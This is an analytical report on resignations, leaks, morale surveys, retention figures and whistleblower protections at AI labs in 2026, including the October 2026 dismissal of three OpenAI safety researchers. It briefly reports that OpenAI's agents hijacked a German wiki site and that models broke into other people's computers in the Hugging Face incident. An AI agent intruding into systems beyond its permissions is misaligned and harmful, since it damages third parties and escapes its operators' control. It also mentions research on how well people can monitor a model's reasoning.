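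Sharma's resignation letter is harder to classify. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for resigning, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter described having repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", and constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. This could mean that managers had overruled the safeguards team. But Sharma saw the same difficulty in society and in personal life, so it could also be a remark about human weakness. As head of a safety team, Sharma probably knew of concrete examples, but the letter gives none, so it isn't evidence for either reading.

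After OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT, Hitzig argued in The New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs without expecting anyone to profit from this information through advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) noted that Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, and that Hitzig did not object to advertising as such.

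Hitzig feared that OpenAI would eventually break its promises about the ads because it was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). Hitzig also suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to pay for free access, or giving an independent body real power over how the company used people's data. The essay expresses a disagreement with management, and outsiders will be able to check its prediction. It isn't evidence of dysfunction, because a company can make a decision like this in an orderly way after consulting everyone.

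Robinson came closest to describing a dysfunctional organisation, in an essay titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of major models. Robinson was therefore probably among the people best placed to see how OpenAI's testing fitted around its deadlines.

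*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson describing former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But Robinson thought OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection against any one person's mistake.

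The essay also contains a claim about hiring that OpenAI could easily check. In three and a half years there, Robinson had "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running nuclear reactors. Robinson can't have met everyone at a company that size, but someone who wrote its safety reports would probably have met such experts if they had been important to the work.

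Robinson considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but Bot Mutiny reported that Robinson and colleagues were so busy that they seldom had time to discuss big changes, let alone make them. Lack of time is a different obstacle from the ones Morrison and Milliken described, since staff at OpenAI may have been free to speak and managers may even have been willing to listen.

Robinson's essay does not name a test that OpenAI skipped or an executive who ignored a warning. Some of its points, such as that researchers can only roughly measure whether a model shares human values, concern the state of the science and would apply to any company. OpenAI replied that it was making significant changes to security, monitoring and outside testing, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, so Robinson's picture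 of a company rushing towards every launch seems incomplete.

Fears about AI in general can be hard to separate from complaints about management. Two testers might agree that a model received three weeks of testing. One thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years and calls this reckless, while the other thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing bug and calls it thorough. They disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about how well the company is run. A reader can therefore learn more about the company from the length of the testing than from whether a tester called it reckless or thorough.

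Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware executive, left OpenAI in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, 2026). She added that she deeply respected Altman and the team, and that her concern was about the process. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true, because a company can reach an acceptable agreement too hastily.

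Money can affect how much weight a resignation deserves. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares there would have vested, giving up a potentially large sum. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, although Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Robinson hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was "mine alone". These facts are relevant to motives but reveal little about whether the criticisms are accurate.

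Most departing staff reveal nothing. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI in the same week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned. By then half of xAI's founders had gone, but Wu and Ba both posted friendly farewells. Outsiders can't tell from such posts whether they were happy or wanted to keep their options open.

### What followed

Coxon attracted far more attention than the others. The announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, also reported calls for Anthropic to list the risk of catastrophe in the documents it was preparing for investors. Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act, but Coxon can't have inspired her bill to regulate advanced AI, because she had already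 introduced it.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argued that this attention could have achieved more. Coxon named no dangerous project that a company could stop, published no emails and proposed no law. Forlini thought more details might already have led to some action. Forlini also saw an advantage in the vagueness, because other researchers might be more willing to speak if they didn't feel they had to prove a case.

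Meta's chatbot rules support Forlini's main point. Horwitz's article identified specific sentences, and Meta could delete them within days. OpenAI could not fix a "broken" culture so quickly, even if its executives fully agreed with Robinson's essay. They would have to hire different people and leave longer gaps between launches, a much bigger change than editing a document. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the size of the change requested as to the quality of the evidence.

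It is less clear what the "Right to Warn" letter achieved. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline for staff when the letter appeared, though the signers wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. The company had also already promised to remove some of the harshest terms from its exit agreements after Vox published them in May, so the letter can't have caused either change. The signers probably kept up the pressure and gave lawmakers a list of things to ask for, but nobody can say how much would have changed without them.

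No public evidence links any change at either company to Sharma's letter or Hitzig's essay. It is too early to judge the effect of Robinson's, and most of the improvements OpenAI listed in its reply were already under way because of the Hugging Face incident. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to growing concern among AI researchers, including the July letter. But both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other people's computers, which gave them good reason to pause even without the letter.

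## How far leaks and morale figures can be trusted

Almost all accounts of low morale at AI companies come from people who chose to speak and whom reporters chose to quote. People who enjoy their jobs rarely contact a newspaper to say so, and editors have little interest in stories about contented teams. Leaks therefore overrepresent unhappy people, and coverage gives too much weight to the angriest things they said.

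### Who talks and who gets quoted

Press reports can use one employee's remark to describe the morale of thousands. CXM's *Meta's Employee Morale Crisis* described Applied AI, Meta's unit of about 6,500 people, partly through one worker's comparison with a "gulag". In May 2026, a Wired article described Meta as a company where "everyone is unhappy". AInauten's *Meta's New Reality* says Wired spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees, and Gadget Review's *Meta Exec Admits Employees Feel Crushed by Zuckerberg's Leadership* attributes the phrase to one person at Instagram. Meta had about 78,000 employees at the time. Interviews with a dozen or so people can establish that managers transferred staff by email, but they can't establish how many employees are unhappy.

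Claims also tend to get stronger as other outlets repeat them. At a staff meeting in June that was later leaked, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". PetaPixel's *Meta is Increasing the Snack Budget After Staff Morale Plummets* (2026) reports that he then said it was "maybe not the worst" in 20 years, and that the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, was probably worse. These hedges are missing from IBTimes UK's later article, *Meta's Own CTO Says Worker Morale Has Hit a Historic Low*.

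Anonymous sources are often right. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. According to TNW's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta confirmed the figure but said that it applied to scenarios for certain teams and that the company never meant to cut 60% of its overall staff. The sources were accurate, but the number alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of the plan.

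Counting leaks is a poor way to compare companies, because some leak more easily than others. Reuters had scores of Meta's internal documents, posts and recordings, partly because thousands of employees can read the company's message boards. Larger companies also have more potential sources. If one employee in 1,000 spoke to a reporter each year, Meta would have about 78 sources and a lab of 3,000 people would have three, even if morale were the same at both.

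### Reasons to keep quiet

Some unhappy staff have a financial reason to keep quiet. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic own shares that could become far more valuable once the companies go public, and a scandal could lower the price. Researchers who leave Google for these companies have the same reason, since Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that such shares were part of what attracted them.

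Others fear dismissal or a lawsuit. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever was right, the firings might have discouraged colleagues with similar worries from speaking up.

These pressures don't simply cancel out the bias towards complaint, because they differ between companies. Meta's shares trade publicly, so its employees can sell them as they receive them, while someone at a private company may have years of pay that depends on a future stock market listing.

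### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. TNW published an article based on this report, then on 18 August added a correction at the top quoting an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It left the original article unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

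The two sides agree on the main change, which made senior staff in existing teams responsible for different subjects, such as cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW also reported that nobody seemed to have lost a job and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, was staying to work on AI that improves itself. In its published reply, OpenAI did not dispute either point.

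They disagree about whether to call this "disbanding". OpenAI's reply listed leaders by subject but named nobody in charge of Preparedness as a whole, which fits the Financial Times' description fairly well. It could also fit a team that still meets and shares its tests under new managers. A staff list or a separate budget would help settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

For safety, the agreed change matters more than the word used for it. When different people judge biological and cyber risks, someone still has to compare their findings and notice any danger that falls between the two subjects, and this would be true even if OpenAI had kept the team's name. Jain or the company's Safety Advisory Group may do this.

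The disputed word spread quickly. CTech put "disbands" in its headline and credited the Financial Times in the text. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), was more careful. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, stated the closure as fact two days before TNW published the denial. All of these relied on the same Financial Times report, but someone who saw them all might feel much surer than someone who had read only that report.

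The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team that February is much less doubtful. Platformer broke the story, and its writer disclosed having a boyfriend at Anthropic, but this conflict of interest hardly matters because OpenAI confirmed to Ropek that the transfers had happened.

### What three complaints are worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can help show how much a leak should change someone's mind. Suppose half the staff of a troubled unit are seriously unhappy, compared with 5% in a healthy one. An observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain unit of 6,500 people is in trouble. Then three of its members complain anonymously to a reporter. All the numbers in this example are invented except the size of the unit.

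The unit has 325 seriously unhappy members even if it is healthy, and 3,250 if it is in trouble. If each of them has a 1% chance of talking to the reporter, the reporter can expect about three sources in a healthy unit and about 32 in a troubled one. The chance of finding at least three is 63% in the healthy unit and almost 100% in the troubled one, so complaints from at least three people are only 1.58 times as likely if the unit is in trouble.

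The observer's 20% probability is equivalent to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.58 gives odds of 0.395, which is a probability of 0.395/1.395, or about 28%. The complaints should therefore make the observer slightly more worried.

If a researcher had instead picked three employees at random and all three had turned out to be seriously unhappy, the probability that the unit was troubled would rise from 20% to 99.6%, because that outcome is 1,000 times as likely in the troubled unit (0.5³ compared with 0.05³). Readers who treat three volunteers as a random sample wrongly draw roughly this conclusion.

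The size of the unit also matters. Under the same assumptions, three complaints would be about 1,400 times as likely in a troubled lab of 100 people as in a healthy one of that size, which would have only five unhappy people. In practice the ratio would be lower, since three friends with the same grievance might go to a reporter together.

For a leaked survey or a memo, the observer has to estimate the two chances directly. The table starts from 20% each time.

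| Evidence | Chance if the unit is in trouble | Chance if it is healthy | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three anonymous complaints | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.58 | 28% |
| A leaked company-wide survey showing a sharp fall in morale | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| A memo in which the chief executive admits mistakes | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |

The survey covers far more people than the complaints do, but morale can collapse across a company while people in one unit remain fairly happy. Mark Zuckerberg's memo of June 2026 gets the highest ratio because chief executives rarely admit mistakes without a reason, especially when they know a memo may leak. He also promised in it to find new roles for people Meta had moved into training its models, which ties the admission more closely to Applied AI.

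The three ratios aren't independent, so multiplying them all would raise the probability too far, to 93%. The chief executive may have written the memo after seeing the survey or reading the complaints in the news.

The least certain number is the chance that an unhappy employee will talk to a reporter. If unhappy staff in a healthy unit had only a 0.2% chance of contacting the reporter, perhaps because few colleagues shared their anger, three complaints would raise the probability that the unit is unhealthy to about 90% instead of 28%. The 28% figure is probably closer for Meta, where staff leak often, but three complaints deserve much more attention at a company that almost never leaks.

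### Leaked surveys

Meta surveys its staff twice a year, and the results have leaked repeatedly. The share of favourable answers fell from 74% to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to TNW, which cited the Reuters investigation. TNW did not say how many people replied, and Meta declined to comment on its internal data.

This 19-point fall is weak evidence about Applied AI in particular, because most of it must have come from other units. Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, so Applied AI made up about 9% of the company. Assuming that people in every unit were equally likely to reply, even a drop in Applied AI's score from 74% to zero would have lowered the company's score by only about six points.

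A leaker can also choose which answers to pass on. About 29,000 people took Facebook's survey in 2018, according to AlphaStreet's *Survey reveals low employee morale at Facebook*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The share who were optimistic about the company's future fell from 84% to 52%, but the overall favourability score fell only from 73% to 70%. A reporter who received only one of these results could have described either a collapse or a slight dip, depending on which one was leaked.

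The 2018 survey also seems to conflict with Bosworth's memory of that year as probably the worst for morale. The overall score was 70% in 2018 and 55% in 2026, so if the two scores are comparable, morale was much worse in 2026. Meta may have changed the questions, or Bosworth may have remembered the public scandal more vividly than the mood in the office.

Bad publicity doesn't always lower morale figures by much. *Does Facebook Make the World Better?* (Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel) reports that in 2021, after months of damaging headlines, 50% of Facebook's staff said the company made the world better, down from 53% in 2018.

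Leaked survey results can also go out of date quickly. A survey at Meta in spring 2023, during its earlier layoffs, found that 26% of respondents were confident in the company's leaders and 43% felt valued, down 15 points since October. An account in Digital Planet attributes the figures to one anonymous person. *Meta millennial morale improves as the La Croix flows* (Counts, 2023) reports that morale was recovering by September, partly because the company had brought back perks such as happy hours.

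All these surveys cover people who still worked at the company and chose to answer. Some may have answered more favorably than they felt because they feared a manager could identify them.

### Retention and departures

The most widely quoted retention figures for AI labs come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). It counted how many people hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The firm used LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may forget to update. It did not report how many hires each percentage was based on. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI units separately.

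SignalFire's 2025 retention figures for individual labs predate the reorganisations at Meta and most of the upheaval at OpenAI described in earlier sections. Its newest report, SignalFire (2026), does not update them. It instead gives an attrition rate of about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies.

SignalFire also has a commercial interest in the subject. It invests in start-ups and uses the same data to help them recruit, so a much-quoted report advertises its services. It followed the 2025 report with *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. None of this makes the figures wrong, but Anthropic's recruiter had little reason to look for flaws in them.

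Zeki Data, a British company, supplied newer figures to Nolan in August 2026. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and may have missed others. Its main measure is the number of people who join for each one who leaves.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Joiners per leaver (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
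|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

DeepMind comes second on retention but last on joiners per leaver. The two figures are from different dates, and DeepMind's ratio of joiners to leavers was about 12 in the spring of 2023, so it may have become worse at keeping people. But the ratio also depends heavily on hiring. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10 even though their turnover is the same. Much of Anthropic's lead probably reflects how fast it has grown.

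Meta's ranking in SignalFire's data depended just as much on the measure used. Meta had the lowest retention of the four in May 2025. Three months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) put it near the top for engineers hired per engineer lost, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) called it "Best in Show". Meta was then hiring aggressively, weeks after Tijmen Blankevoort described its AI group as miserable.

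Retellings can change what a retention figure measures. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had joined the previous month and had barely had time to leave.

Departure counts look more alarming when they are given without the size of the group or the period covered. Nolan reported heavy losses from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left. The paper came out in 2021, so that is about 11% a year. If SignalFire's 9% is an annual rate, the AlphaFold2 authors left only slightly faster than ordinary engineers at big technology companies. The loss could still hurt DeepMind badly, because one of the 13 was John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The count also excludes authors who stayed but moved to other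 projects, as most of the original group reportedly did.

Nolan's evidence about morale at DeepMind is more limited than the evidence about departures. The morale evidence comes from three current and two former employees, who also mentioned large offers from competitors and frustration at Google's position in the AI race.

Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, according to TNW. The count doesn't include the total number of executives, and 12 departures would be an exodus from a group of 40 but might be normal for a fast-growing company with 200. It also mixes different reasons for leaving. Brad Lightcap left to start something new, whereas Fidji Simo moved to a part-time advisory role after being diagnosed with a chronic illness.

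### Employee review sites

Glassdoor's *Meta reviews*, which drew on 18,111 reviews in mid-2026, reported that 53% of reviewers would recommend Meta to a friend and 43% approved of Zuckerberg. Fortune (2021) reported that his approval rating in Glassdoor's 2021 survey was 88%, down from more than 93% in previous years.

Ratings on Comparably, a competing site, are much more positive. *Meta Outlook Employee Reviews* gives staff confidence in the company's future a score of 78 out of 100, or an A-, based on 7,776 ratings. *eNPS at Meta* places the company in the top fifth of large employers for staff willingness to recommend working there. Both results are hard to reconcile with Meta's own survey.

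One likely reason is that old reviews dilute new ones. Meta's average on Glassdoor is 3.5 stars out of 5. If every review counted equally, 1,000 new one-star reviews would lower the average only to about 3.4. People also decide for themselves whether to post, and an outsider can't tell how many of the reviewers work on AI.

A poll taken on a fixed date avoids the problem of old reviews. In May 2022 the workplace forum Blind polled Meta staff for Fortune (2022) about their confidence in Zuckerberg's leadership. About 33% were less confident than a year earlier, 27% were more confident and 40% saw no change. But Blind's users chose to join a site known for complaints about employers, so even this fairly mild result may overstate the loss of confidence.

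### A ranking for the next leak

The following list ranks evidence that a particular AI unit is in trouble, roughly from strongest to weakest. Ten articles based on the same source count as one piece of evidence.

1. A survey of the unit itself, with the number of replies and an earlier result for comparison. None of Meta's leaked surveys meets this standard.
2. An admission by executives about that unit, or an internal document that the company confirms is genuine.
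3. A company-wide survey that shows a large change, with the wording of the questions.
4. Named insiders who describe the same problem independently and from first-hand experience.
5. Turnover figures for the unit that separate people who quit from people the company dismissed.
6. Several anonymous sources whose accounts a reporter has checked against one another. They deserve more weight if the unit is small or the company rarely leaks.
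7. Review-site scores, a single anonymous quotation, or an unsupported forum post such as the allegation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions.

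## How companies respond to disclosure and what the law protects

The most trustworthy leaks are often the riskiest for an employee to make. A company can ignore an anonymous remark, but when it confirms that a leaked document is genuine, it knows that someone took it and can often work out who had access. Whether it can lawfully dismiss the leaker depends on what the document contains and who received it.

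### What each side needs to protect

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run it without the company's safeguards. Descriptions of a security system help attackers, and records of conversations with a chatbot may contain users' medical or financial secrets.

Leaks can also damage safety work. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised security concerns. Korbak and two colleagues, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards, wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

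The public has the strongest claim to information when a company knows of a danger that outsiders can't discover. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about this for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. If an employee had told the wiki's owners earlier, they would have had a chance to protect themselves.

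Employees can often report a safety problem without revealing sensitive information. For example, a tester can tell a regulator that the company skipped a biological weapons test without sending the test questions, which might be dangerous. This is harder when the evidence is itself sensitive, such as when the only evidence of a weak security system is a description of how to get through it.

In 2024 Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, especially its last demand, about publishing confidential information. He argued that staff should not make this judgement alone. He pointed out that staff at AI labs had long been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, and thought this freedom depended on their keeping confidential information to themselves. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, a blog post about the company, doubted that confidentiality was the only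 limit on what staff could say, but agreed that the last demand was "asking a lot".

### From contracts to dismissals

Most companies start by having new employees sign a contract to keep confidential information secret, usually even after they leave. Companies then limit who can see what, as Meta does with the special badges for TBD Lab. These restrictions leave fewer people who could leak, but also fewer who might notice a problem or connect scattered warnings like those before the Hugging Face incident.

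After a leak, a company can check who opened a file, compare small differences between copies, or ask to inspect employees' phones. It can then warn, dismiss or sue the person it identifies. Lawsuits are unattractive because they can expose the company's own documents.

Meta has been unusually open about dismissing leakers. In February 2025 it told The Verge that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees after an investigation found they had shared confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to dismiss more. It said leaking broke its rules "no matter the intent". The dismissals followed a series of leaks from staff meetings, including one at which Mark Zuckerberg had complained about leaks. Meta did not name the employees or disclose what each had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had exposed wrongdoing.

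The twenty people dismissed were about one in 3,700 of Meta's employees. The dismissals may have frightened many others, but they didn't stop the leaks. Reporters obtained the chatbot rules that August and many memos and recordings in 2026. One possible reason is that the layoffs and transfers of 2026 gave staff new grievances and left some with less to lose.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to pressure departing employees to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

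Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, said the paperwork and his messages with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested shares within 60 days if he refused to sign. According to The New York Times, the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. Few people could make that choice easily, and those who accepted the terms said nothing, so the number of public critics before May 2024 is a poor guide to how many former staff were worried.

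The day after Vox's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman may have signed them without reading the relevant clauses, but that would still mean no senior person had objected to those clauses.

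Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" some terms, which is weaker than cancelling them. Still, the exit agreements are one of the clearest examples of a disclosure changing how a company treats later ones. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and David Robinson and others have since criticised OpenAI openly after leaving.

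### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK, citing The Information, said the dismissals followed an internal investigation but that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and The Decoder described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman.

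Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz summarised. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

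The main official reason was a different document, a set of ideas about safety that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during the investigation because he could not remember everyone he had sent it to.

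OpenAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to receive shares worth nearly $1 million. It offered him the shares if he signed the exit documents, but he refused. New employees wait about a year for their first shares, so a dismissal in that period will often come before a large payment, even though the timing looks suspicious.

OpenAI later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. The two accounts conflict over the memo's role in his dismissal, and OpenAI has not published a record of the dismissal meeting. If Aschenbrenner is right, the company punished him for taking a concern to the people responsible for overseeing the company, which would be more troubling than punishing a leak to the press.

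### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning, and had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the testing group Apollo Research, worked on evaluations and monitorability and took part in OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

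OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it added that the decision had followed "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

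The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted a short explanation.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him in conversation, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a letter. He added that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it, so he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

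Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News reported that he thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

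Wang says an executive had given her access to an email inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. The executive's messages appeared together with her own, and she says she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. OpenAI told the Journal that the three researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" would fit Wang's account of the inbox, and "handling" Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outsiders. IT requests and messages from managers could show whether they had permission, but most of those records belong to OpenAI.

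Constantin (2026) later wrote, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. This setting is weak evidence of misconduct, since many people use it only to guard against hackers, but it also makes it harder for the researchers to prove what they didn't send.

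OpenAI has not said what information the three shared, who received it or which rules they broke. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, the company had a stronger reason to act than if the researchers had only discussed safety methods, because attackers could use such details. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source of The Information's article about Astra, and say nobody at OpenAI asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

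It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed them merely for holding inconvenient views. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, a term Wang had coined, and the company evidently didn't dismiss them all. But it might have treated a minor breach more harshly because the employees it dismissed were outspoken. The best test would be how OpenAI treated others who made similar mistakes, but it hasn't disclosed this.

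Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked about this in a letter on 29 October. They asked 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

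The researchers claim that the dismissals had a chilling effect, making former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why". A chilling effect is plausible because OpenAI didn't explain exactly which messages to METR were forbidden, so a cautious employee might stop talking to METR altogether and not send even the messages that are allowed.

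The evidence for a chilling effect comes from three former OpenAI employees who have reason to think badly of the dismissals. Nobody has published a survey of the company's safety staff or a count of internal reports before and after 1 October. Even a fall in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could also mean the company had fixed some of the problems.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR in its November pilot of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but argued that it fell short of Altman's September pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The dismissals might have contributed to this shortfall, or full access might have been harder to arrange than Altman had expected.

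### Who can report what, and to whom

Employment in California, as in most of the United States, is generally "at will", so a company can dismiss someone for a bad reason or no reason unless a law forbids that reason. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to prove that the three researchers broke its rules, but the researchers would have to show that it dismissed them for something the law protects.

The table summarises the main laws as they stood in December 2026.

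| Law | Who can use it | What they can disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
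| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| National Labor Relations Act (US) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Pay and working conditions, when acting with or for colleagues | Colleagues, unions, the labour board or the press |
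| US securities rules | Anyone, including staff of private companies | A possible breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | Serious AI dangers, breaches of federal law, or security lapses | Regulators, Congress or a manager |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would probably not meet this definition.

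The act also bans contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard is especially important when an employee both raised a concern and broke a rule.

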